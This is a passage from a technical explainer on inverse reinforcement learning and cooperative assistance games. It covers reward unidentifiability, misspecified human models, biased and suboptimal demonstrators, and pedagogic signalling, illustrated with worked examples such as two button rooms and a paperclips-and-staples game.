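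The first theorem also allows her planner to change arbitrarily from one building to the next, which is implausible for a real person. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This excludes many planners, but not one that always makes the worst choice, because that rule is just as consistent as always making the best one.

### Why simplicity need not help

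Many incorrect hypotheses fit any set of data, and scientists usually dismiss the contrived ones by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann present three planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate, that are very simple but wrong as accounts of a person.

| Planner | Reward function | The supervisor in the two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward function | 0 everywhere | wants nothing and presses E anyway |
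| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | likes pressing E and therefore presses it |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | hates pressing E and always does what she hates |

With the first pair, a learner has no reason to do anything for her. With the second, it copies her actions, including her mistakes. With the third, it avoids whatever she does.

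Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of an object. A program that prints a compatible pair can be made to print the policy with a short addition that applies the planner to the reward function. With another short addition, it can print any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

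A similar argument applies to signs. Let $-p$ be the planner that responds to each reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative. If $(p,R)$ fits the supervisor's behaviour, so does $(-p,-R)$, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. A preference for simplicity therefore barely helps distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

How much these additions lengthen a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair requires an enormous program, but that person would already have to know which pair is true. They therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, are short to write. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but Armstrong and Mindermann don't say how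 short these operations must be. The NIPS referee had asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in the submitted draft. The limit matters because, under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair 10 bits shorter starts out about a thousand times as likely.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result much. The indifferent planner with zero reward runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can be almost as fast if the planner can inspect the program that computes the reward.

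### Is the true pair more complex?

The argument so far shows that the true pair can't be much simpler than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it is more complex, in which case a preference for simplicity would favor the degenerate pairs.

One of their reasons is that a realistic planner must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to account for such differences, whereas the degenerate pairs describe a supervisor who never makes a mistake or always does. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle involving gambles.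 The answers differed, and some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from errors without finding one.

These are good reasons to think that the true pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the supervisor's policy, which is complicated too. If her brain produces that policy by combining wants with a way of planning, the shortest program for the policy may contain both, and the true pair would then be about as simple as any other.

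A similar argument could also be made against physics. A theory could list every event and add a law that whatever is on the list happens. It would fit every observation, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding laws of nature. The comparison is limited because experiments can usually distinguish two proposed laws, whereas planner-reward pairs that agree on the whole policy predict the same behaviour in every situation, including ones that never arise.

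The conjecture therefore remains open. The reversed-sign problem doesn't depend on it, because even if the true pair is the simplest, its negative is almost as simple.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

A learner could use a rule to exclude the degenerate pairs, for example by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the learner could then combine two degenerate pairs, using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the others, to divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

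Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that it can't deduce from observations. They compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions.

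If the learner asks the supervisor what she wants, her answer is also behaviour, and the learner still has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. People's reports of their values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Another possible source is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that loses only if he has one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are negatives of each other here, and both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, someone could check whether it estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's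 manner, and whether it calls when they are high or when they are low. But this works only if the program's parts are labelled correctly, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

The choice of assumptions also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose a misleading advertisement makes people buy a product. The learner can conclude that they want the product, or that they still don't want it and the advertisement led them to act against their wants. Both explanations fit the purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a learner has overridden a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour has high regret. But to calculate that regret, the learner must already have chosen a reward function and a model of how she acts on it.

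### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that might be enough in practice to infer a supervisor's reward function. One is that the supervisor is close to optimal. The other is that the learner knows her reward function for some tasks, so it can learn from those tasks how she plans and use this to interpret her behaviour in others.

They represented her planner by a value iteration network, a neural network that approximates the repeated calculation of state values. It takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. When the learner knows the rewards for some tasks, it first adjusts the network until it reproduces her behaviour on those tasks. Then it freezes the network and adjusts the unknown reward functions until the network's output matches her behaviour on the remaining tasks. When the learner knows none of the rewards, the network starts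 out as a noisily rational planner, and the learner adjusts it to fit her behaviour while also inferring the rewards.

The simulated supervisors moved around a grid with attractive and unattractive locations, where a move sometimes sent them sideways. One type could see only nearby rewards. Others overestimated or underestimated the chance that a move would go as intended. Two more had hyperbolic discounting, which makes people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days but take the \$100 once the 30 days have passed. Of these two, the naive one walked towards a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route around it.

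Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this hurt reward inference more than learning the bias helped, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the supervisor's rationality therefore did better. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases. A more accurate network would reduce the loss, so their result doesn't show that biases are unlearnable.

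### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Most IRL methods assume a planner, so in practice the question is usually how much harm a wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that assumes planner $f$ while the supervisor follows planner $g$. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward function $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function. They determine which errors in the assumed planner still give $R_h$ the same optimal policies as $R^*$, or the same ranking of all policies, in the environment where the learner observed the supervisor.

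| Assumed supervisor | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal | none | none, since even a correct model doesn't determine the ranking |
| Boltzmann-rational | any planner that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong noise level |
| Softly optimal | no simple description | a wrong entropy weight |

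For example, if the supervisor's finger slips on 20% of presses regardless of the rewards, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can misjudge how much better button E is, but it still correctly concludes that E is better.

The tolerance doesn't extend to every noisy supervisor. A softly optimal one values randomness for its own sake, so she may usually choose the action that earns less reward. Suppose one button leads to a room with ten equivalent buttons, while another gives a reward of 1 immediately and leads to a room with a single button. Everything after that is the same. The ten buttons bring an entropy bonus of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 one step later, which discounting halves to 1.15, so she chooses the ten-button room about 54% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that this choice earns more reward. A model of someone acting alone also doesn't fit a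 supervisor who chooses her actions in order to teach, as a later section explains.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022 Skalse and Abate thought small errors would probably do little damage. They tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) by measuring how far apart two reward functions are. The ordinary distance between their values is misleading. Doubling a reward function can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a very small reward function is close to its own negative, which ranks them in the opposite way. Their measure therefore removes potential shaping and S′-redistribution, then rescales what remains to the same size. The resulting distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same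 way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. The distance between rewards A and B is 0 in the old building and 1 in the rewired one.

By this measure, any error in the discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of 0.5 or more, which Skalse and Abate call very large. This holds in any environment where actions make some difference to what happens next. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result on transition probabilities to every policy that can be computed from the optimal action values. The discount factor result is a serious difficulty for studies of people, since published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

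The two rooms show where the large errors come from. Suppose the supervisor's discount factor is 0.5 but the learner believes it is 0.51. If the learner assigns a reward of $x$ to each step in the east room, it infers that each press of E has a reward of $1.39 - 0.51x$. With the supervisor's actual discount factor, E's advantage under this reward function is $1.39 - 0.01x$. If the learner has settled on $x = 200$, the advantage is negative and W appears to be the better button. But the learner would then have to assign a reward of 200 to each step in the east room and −100.6 to each press of E, which almost cancel once the east room's reward is discounted. For the values of $x$ considered earlier, between −2.77 and 5.55, the error in the discount factor changes E's advantage by less than 0.06.

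Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of these results, provided that the set still includes the true one. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show that a typical error is large.

Skalse and Abate also consider a supervisor whose policy always stays close to the one the learner's model predicts. They prove that if the model is continuous, as the Boltzmann-rational and softly optimal models are, even a tiny difference in the policy can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, a supervisor for whom E is better by 0.01 presses it 50.25% of the time, and one for whom W is better by 0.01 presses E 49.75% of the time. A slight error can make the learner mistake one for the other, although their rankings are opposite. If the supervisor is this close to indifferent, always pressing the wrong button reduces her total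 reward by only 0.02. But the mistake is serious if she cares a great deal and chooses almost at random because the buttons confuse her.

### When a known bias is informative

A bias does less harm if the learner knows about it, and it can even help. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased supervisors by changing one part of a perfect planner's calculation. For example, they modeled optimism by making good outcomes seem more likely than they are, and short-sightedness by lowering the discount factor. They used simulations because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so nobody can check what a learner infers about it.

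The first test used 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states and two actions. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated the probability of every candidate exactly, using the correct planner. With enough data and at a suitable strength, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses made the true reward function easier to identify than perfect behaviour did. With 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism helped most, followed by a distorted sense of control over chance events and then by Boltzmann-rational noise. Many other bias strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

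A bias helps with inferring rewards when it makes supervisors with different reward functions behave differently. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a driver who plans well merges the same way whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver begins to pass on the right if they care about speed, and otherwise stays in lane.

The two rooms have the same property. Suppose the supervisor is softly optimal but ignores the future, and the learner knows this. She presses E 80% of the time under reward A, and half the time under reward B because pressing the button itself gives no reward. The learner can therefore tell the two rewards apart, which it couldn't do if she looked ahead. This works because it is comparing only two candidates. The learner can't infer from her behaviour what the rooms are worth to her, so if any reward function were possible, it would still be missing one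 number for each room.

Assuming the wrong planner can leave a learner worse off than not observing the supervisor. Suppose the short-sighted supervisor has reward B, and the learner starts out considering reward B and a reward of zero everywhere equally likely. It sees her press E five times and W five times. If it knows that she ignores the future, these presses are equally likely under both reward functions, so the probability it gives B stays at 50%. If it assumes that she looks ahead, it expects her to press E 80% of the time under reward B, so the probability it gives B falls to about 10%.

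Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that learners that treated a biased supervisor as noisy sometimes did worse than learners that ignored her behaviour and kept their prior. Assuming the right type of bias was better than assuming noise, even when the assumed strength was wrong. This is encouraging because psychologists may know that people are short-sighted without knowing by how much. But each simulated supervisor had a single bias from a list the experimenters had written, whereas real people have several at once, including some not yet discovered.

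### Limits on how badly a supervisor performs

Instead of a full model of the supervisor's mistakes, the learner could rely on a limit to how much they cost her. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take this approach with several imperfect supervisors who share a reward function. A policy's occupancy $d$ is the share of discounted time it spends on each combination of state and action, so its average reward is $r \cdot d$. If supervisor $k$ has occupancy $d_k$ and is known to fall short of the best average by at most $\epsilon_k$, the feasible set contains the reward functions for which

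$$\max_{d'} \; r\cdot d' - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \quad\text{for every } k$$

The method makes no assumption about why the supervisors act suboptimally. Each supervisor adds a constraint, which never enlarges the feasible set.

Kim and colleagues use rewards that are never negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions. In the two rooms, let each press of E earn a reward of $q/2$ and each press of W earn $(1-q)/2$, whichever room the supervisor is in. Suppose the first supervisor presses E 80% of the time and falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.1 per step. Then $q$ is at least 0.375, since at any lower value her presses of E would make her fall short by more than that. A second supervisor who presses E 90% of the time and falls short by at most 0.05 raises the minimum to 0.444. Pressing E is best when $q$ is above 0.5, so the two supervisors' behaviour rules out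 most of the reward functions that favour W, although neither of them always presses E. The value $q = 0.5$, which makes all policies equally good, remains feasible, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees on how close the feasible set comes to the set of rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal. The first applies if some mixture of the supervisors behaves almost optimally. The second applies even if none of them is good, provided that the limits are tight and the supervisors differ enough that every badly wrong reward function would make at least one of them look worse than her limit allows. They also construct data for which maximum entropy IRL, and methods that learn from a ranking of the supervisors, keep a fixed error while the error of their own method can be made as small as desired. In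 experiments on grids and on fine-tuning language models, their method did better than the alternatives they tested.

These inferences depend on the limits being correct. Suppose the first supervisor cares only about pressing E, so $q$ is 1 and she falls short by 0.1. If someone tells the learner that she falls short by at most 0.05, it concludes that $q$ is at most 0.75 and rules out her actual reward function. The learner can't check the limit against her presses, because how far she falls short depends on the reward function it is trying to infer. The limit is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it has to come from someone who already knows roughly how well she performs.

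## The cooperative version: a game in which only the supervisor knows the reward

So far we have assumed that the supervisor acts as if nobody were watching and that the learner only watches. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) dropped both assumptions in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a learner that helps the person it observes, and they found two faults in the obvious plan of inferring her reward function by IRL and then maximising it.

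One fault is that the learner would adopt the supervisor's reward function as its own. A robot can infer from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. Similarly, if the supervisor enjoys being in the east room, a learner that adopted her reward would go and sit there itself. This is easy to fix by making the learner's objective always to maximise the supervisor's reward. It then uses what it infers about her only to work out how to do that.

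The other fault is that IRL assumes she does the task efficiently. Making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to teach it. It would learn more if she showed it where the spare coffee is kept and what to do if the pot has been left on the hot plate too long. Standard IRL doesn't allow for such teaching, or for the robot to ask what a button is for or make a bad first cup under her guidance.

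### The elements of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the situation as a game with two players and one reward function, which they call a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. Many later papers call it an assistance game. It has the following elements:

- a set of states $s$, which both players can see
- a set of actions $a$ for the supervisor and a set of actions $u$ for the learner
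- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a,u)$, which depend on both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters $\theta$, and a reward function $r(s,a,u;\theta)$
- a probability distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over the first state and the reward parameter
- a discount factor $\gamma$

The parameter $\theta$ stands for everything about the reward that the learner doesn't know. In the two-room example, $\theta$ could have two values, one for reward A (the supervisor likes pressing E) and one for reward B (she likes being in the east room).

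Before the first step, $s_0$ and $\theta$ are drawn from $P_0$. Only the supervisor sees $\theta$, but both players know $P_0$, so she knows how likely the learner considers each reward at the start. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's action. The same reward counts for both, but the learner can't use it as evidence because its policy may depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

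Economists study a related problem in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee who has goals of his own. In CIRL the learner has no goals of its own, so anything it does wrong comes from not knowing $\theta$. Fern and colleagues had also modelled a helper that doesn't know a person's goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so their model leaves out any reason she might have to teach.

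The value of a pair of policies, one for each player, is the discounted reward they can expect together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s_0,\theta)\sim P_0}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,u_t;\theta)\right]$$

An optimal pair makes this as large as possible. Because the expectation is over $\theta$, an optimal pair is a plan for every reward function the supervisor might have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the supervisor sees $\theta$. The formula gives no separate reward for teaching or learning, so the players do either only if it raises the total.

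### Turning two players into one

Cooperative games in which players have private information are very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the others may have seen. The running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. In a CIRL game, though, the only private information is $\theta$, which the supervisor learns at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with a single coordinator, which sees what both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the learner an action and the supervisor a decision rule that lists an action for every value of $\theta$. The supervisor takes the action listed for her own $\theta$. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can infer from her action which values of $\theta$ are still possible.

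The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one decision maker can't see the whole state. By their Theorem 1, there is one hidden state for each combination of world state and reward parameter, and for every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same discounted reward. The two-room example with rewards A and B has four hidden states.

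A decision maker in a POMDP needs to remember only its belief, the probability it gives each hidden state after everything it has seen. Here both players can see the world state, so only the belief $b$ about $\theta$ is left. When the supervisor takes action $a$, it changes to

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\pi(a \mid s,b,\theta)$$

where $\pi$ is her policy. Two histories that lead to the same state and the same belief leave the players with the same problem. The same things can still happen, and each possible reward function is as likely after one history as after the other. Some optimal pair therefore has a learner that looks only at the state and its belief, and a supervisor who looks at these and at $\theta$. In the two rooms, the learner can forget a thousand presses and keep one number, the probability of reward A. The supervisor can calculate that number too, since she has seen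 the same presses.

The formula is Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian IRL, but the supervisor's policy $\pi$ is now part of the solution. If she changes her policy, the same press can indicate a different reward.

### Planning without the decision rules

The coordinator's problem is hard because there are so many decision rules. With $|A|$ actions and $|\Theta|$ reward parameters, there are $|A|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, and the coordinator can pair each with any of the learner's actions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this difficulty in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

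The test problem is set in a kitchen. The supervisor wants one of several recipes, such as a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but can't tell the learner which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing, and they earn a reward of 1 if they complete the right recipe. With two ingredients and six recipes, the supervisor has three actions and therefore 3⁶ = 729 decision rules, each of which assigns an action to every recipe. The learner also has three actions, so the coordinator has 729 × 3 = 2,187 options at every step.

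Planning in a POMDP works backwards from the last step. When the algorithm considers a plan $\sigma$ for the learner, it has therefore already worked out how the learner will respond to each thing the supervisor might do. She knows $\theta$, so the value of each of her actions follows directly:

$$Q(s,a,\sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,u)\,\alpha_{\sigma(a)}(s')$$

Here $s$ includes $\theta$, $u$ is the learner's current action under the plan, and $\alpha_{\sigma(a)}(s')$ is the value of following the plan after $a$. The algorithm fills in the supervisor's best action for each $\theta$ without evaluating her other decision rules. It searches only the learner's own actions, so in the kitchen example it has three options to search instead of 2,187. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

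With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11, a factor of about 3,500. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. With three ingredients, the older method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Approximate versions of the algorithm handled a kitchen with about ten billion states. *AssistanceZero* (2025) has since used a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ reward parameters, while most earlier work had around ten or fewer.

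The new algorithm also allows for an imperfect supervisor. The original reduction assumes that she always takes her best action, but Malik and colleagues allow any rule that turns her action values into probabilities, including the softmax. She may then make mistakes, but her action values still depend on the learner's responses, so the model requires her to foresee them. A supervisor who ignores the learner is easier to handle, since the algorithm can treat her as part of the environment.

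*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of many rounds in which the supervisor's preference can change from one round to the next. In each round, she sees the preference and acts, the learner responds to her action, and then both see the reward. A pair of policies lists her action for each preference and the learner's response to each of her actions. With ten preferences and three actions for each player, there are about 1.6 million such pairs. The paper gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward the best fixed pair would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and a particular game can be much easier.

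### Inverse reinforcement learning as half of a pair

IRL is a special case of the game. In what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call apprenticeship CIRL, the supervisor demonstrates during a learning phase, and the learner then acts alone during a deployment phase. They solve the deployment phase first.

In the deployment phase the learner receives no more information about $\theta$, so its belief stays fixed. The expected reward of any policy it might follow is then

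$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,u_t;\theta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \bar r(s_t,u_t)\right], \qquad \bar r(s,u) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim b}\,[\,r(s,u;\theta)\,]$$

because the order of the two averages doesn't matter. The learner should therefore act as if the mean reward function $\bar r$ were the true one. This is their Theorem 2, which extends a result from Ramachandran and Amir's work on Bayesian IRL.

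If the learner in the two rooms considers A and B equally likely, the mean reward is 1.39 for each step in the east room and 0.69 for each press of E. In the rewired building, where E leads west and W leads east, the two buttons are equally good under this mean reward. Starting in the west room, the learner can expect to earn 1.39 for the supervisor whatever it presses, compared with 2.77 if it knew her reward function.

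Suppose that in the learning phase the supervisor takes whatever action is best for her at that moment, ignoring its effect on the learner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this demonstration by expert. The learner's best response is IRL, in which it infers the probability of each $\theta$ assuming she acted optimally, and then maximises the mean reward. The maximum entropy and Bayesian methods do the same but assume a noisy expert instead of a perfect one.

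So IRL is the right thing to do with an expert demonstration. Theorem 3 says that an expert demonstration need not be the right thing to give a learner that uses IRL. If $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $\mathrm{br}$ stands for the other player's best response, then in some games

$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^E)) \ne \pi^E$$

The proof consists of one small game.

### Paperclips and staples

The supervisor's reward for getting $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start. She acts once and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. Then the learner acts once and can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

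An expert who ignores the learner makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all her options are worth the same, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she makes one of each.

If a learner that expects this behaviour sees two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Under the mean reward, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the learner makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta$ is 0.5. Then 90 of either item are worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

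| She makes | The learner makes | Total | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

A supervisor who knows how the learner will respond is choosing between these totals. She is indifferent between the first two rows when $92(1-\theta) = 51$, at $\theta = 41/92 \approx 0.446$, and between the last two when $92\theta = 51$, at $\theta = 51/92 \approx 0.554$. When $\theta$ is between these values, she should make one of each.

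At $\theta = 0.49$, for example, an expert makes two staples because they are worth 1.02 and one of each would be worth only 1. The learner then makes 90 staples, worth 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If the expert makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the learner then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

The expert and the IRL learner earn an average of 92 × 0.75 = 69 over all values of $\theta$. The supervisor's new policy adds 5 at $\theta = 0.5$, and the gain falls steadily to zero at the edges of the middle interval, 5/92 on either side. The average gain is therefore 25/92 ≈ 0.27. The gain is small because $\theta$ falls in the middle interval only about one time in nine, but one game in which the expert's policy isn't the best response is enough to prove the theorem.

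The learner's same three responses remain best under the supervisor's new policy. Two staples now show that $\theta$ is below 0.446, and one of each shows that it lies in the middle interval, where the mean is still 0.5. Each player's policy is thus a best response to the other's, which Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a pedagogic equilibrium.

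After the supervisor's demonstration, the learner knows only which of three intervals contains $\theta$. A more exact value would hardly help, because the learner has only three actions. If it knew $\theta$ exactly and she could make whatever she liked best, they would earn less than 0.01 more on average. But a demonstration that suits this task may not suit another. Suppose the learner is later offered four paperclips for every staple it gives up. The supervisor would want the exchange if $\theta$ is above 0.2. A learner that has seen her make two staples estimates the mean of $\theta$ as 0.22 and accepts, which is wrong for 45% of the supervisors who would have made two staples.

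Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from this example that designers who build a learner around expert demonstrations should expect experienced users to depart from such demonstrations, because those users have an incentive to.

### A signal in the two rooms

Suppose the supervisor in the two rooms makes no mistakes. In the old building she always presses E, whether she has reward A or reward B. The learner considers the two rewards equally likely and will later take over in the west room of the rewired building. It learns nothing about her reward by watching her, so it can expect to earn only the 1.39 calculated above.

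The two players could agree on a code in advance. A first press of W means that the supervisor cares about the button, and a first press of E means that she cares about the room. After that, she always presses E. A supervisor with reward A then loses 1.39 on the first press, but nothing else changes for her, since both buttons work the same way from either room. Having seen the signal, the learner presses E in the rewired building and earns her 2.77, whereas without it the learner might have settled on W and earned her nothing. A supervisor with reward B presses E first, as she would have done anyway, and the learner now knows to press W for her. Averaged over the two rewards, the code reduces what the supervisor earns by 0.69 and adds 1.39 to what the learner earns for her.

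These sums count the learner's work in full, as the paperclip example does. If the supervisor discounts everything from her first press, and the learner takes over right after it, the 2.77 falls to 1.39 and the signal's benefit barely outweighs what she gives up to send it. If the learner takes over any later, she is better off not sending it. A signal is most worthwhile when the learner's later work matters much more than the demonstration, as with the office supplies, where the supervisor makes two items and the learner makes 90 or 100.

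The code is consistent with the earlier identifiability results. A supervisor who considers only her own reward in this building still behaves the same way under rewards A and B. Under the code, her behaviour also depends on what the learner will do later, and the two rewards produce different data.

The same code also works for the other rewards that fit the old record, which give $x$ for each step in the east room and $1.39 - x/2$ for each press of E. Under any of them, pressing W first lowers the supervisor's reward by 1.39. If $x$ is below 1.39, E is the better button after the rewiring, and a learner that presses it instead of W earns her $2(1.39 - x)$ more. Suppose the learner will press W unless she signals by pressing W first. The signal then raises her total reward only if $x$ is below 0.69. A supervisor with $x = 1$ would gain only 0.77 from the learner's better choice, less than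 the 1.39 she would lose by signaling, so she presses E and the learner later presses the wrong button. As with the paperclips, how much she tells the learner depends on how much the information is worth to her.

She could tell the learner more with a longer code. Three presses can distinguish eight values of $x$, and ten can distinguish about a thousand. Since discounting halves the loss from W at every step, she loses less than 2.77 even with a very long message. But the learner only needs to know whether $x$ is above or below 1.39 to choose a button in the rewired building.

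### Signals that need no agreement

Sometimes the players can work out a code without agreeing on one. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, the learner starts by preparing meat, which both recipes need. If the supervisor ignores the learner, she may begin with any ingredient when she wants soup and with meat or bread when she wants a sandwich, so the learner often can't tell which she wants. In the optimal pair of policies, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing doesn't advance the meal, but the learner, knowing that she would have prepared tomatoes for soup, can infer that she wants a sandwich.

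*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how such a code can arise from the way people act when they are alone. A supervisor and a learner are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The supervisor places a block, and then the learner places one.

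Someone building the first shape alone has to start at the side, while someone building the second could equally well start at the side or on top. An IRL learner therefore considers a block at the side twice as likely under the first shape as under the second. If the learner initially gave the first shape a probability of 1/4, seeing that block raises it only to 0.4, so the learner puts the next block on top and completes the second shape. If the supervisor starts on top instead, the learner is certain that she wants the second shape, so she cannot get the first shape built, however rational the learner believes her to be.

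Now suppose she foresees these responses and allows for a learner that sometimes makes mistakes. If she wants the second shape, she should place her first block on top, since that leaves the learner in no doubt. A learner that expects her to reason like this can conclude from a first block at the side that she wants the first shape. This code loses no reward, because the second shape comes out the same in either order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every goal has a distinct signal of this kind, and sending it loses no reward, one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair. They compare the code to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people choose without discussing it because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting when nobody has set the time.

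This reasoning has no starting point in the two rooms. A supervisor who makes no mistakes and ignores the learner presses E under both rewards, so an IRL learner has no reason to connect W with either reward. Pressing W would therefore gain her nothing, and she would lose 1.39. The opposite code, in which W means that she cares about the room, works just as well, since a supervisor with reward B loses the same 1.39 by pressing W first. Each code is part of an optimal pair, and the players have to settle on one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this coordination problem to later work.

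### What both players have to know

A code is useful only if it is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. If the supervisor and the learner use opposite codes in the two rooms, the learner presses the wrong button for both kinds of supervisor and earns nothing, whereas without any code it would have earned 1.39 on average.

The office supplies example has the same danger. Suppose the learner makes 90 paperclips when it sees two staples and 90 staples when it sees two paperclips. If the supervisor expects this, their average reward is about 68.3, close to the best possible 69.3, and neither could do better by changing only their own policy. But if she follows the usual code while the learner uses the reversed one, the average is only 24.8. Hadfield-Menell found a similar risk in a game where the supervisor is still learning which of several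 options is best. Treating her choices purely as messages can be optimal there, but it can also do arbitrarily badly if the learner decodes them wrongly.

The code works only if both players know it. If only the supervisor knows it, she gives up 1.39 to press W, and the learner takes the press for a slip. If only the learner knows it, the supervisor presses E first as usual, and the learner concludes that she has reward B even if she has reward A. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that the pair does better when the supervisor teaches and the learner doesn't expect it than when the learner expects teaching and the supervisor doesn't teach.

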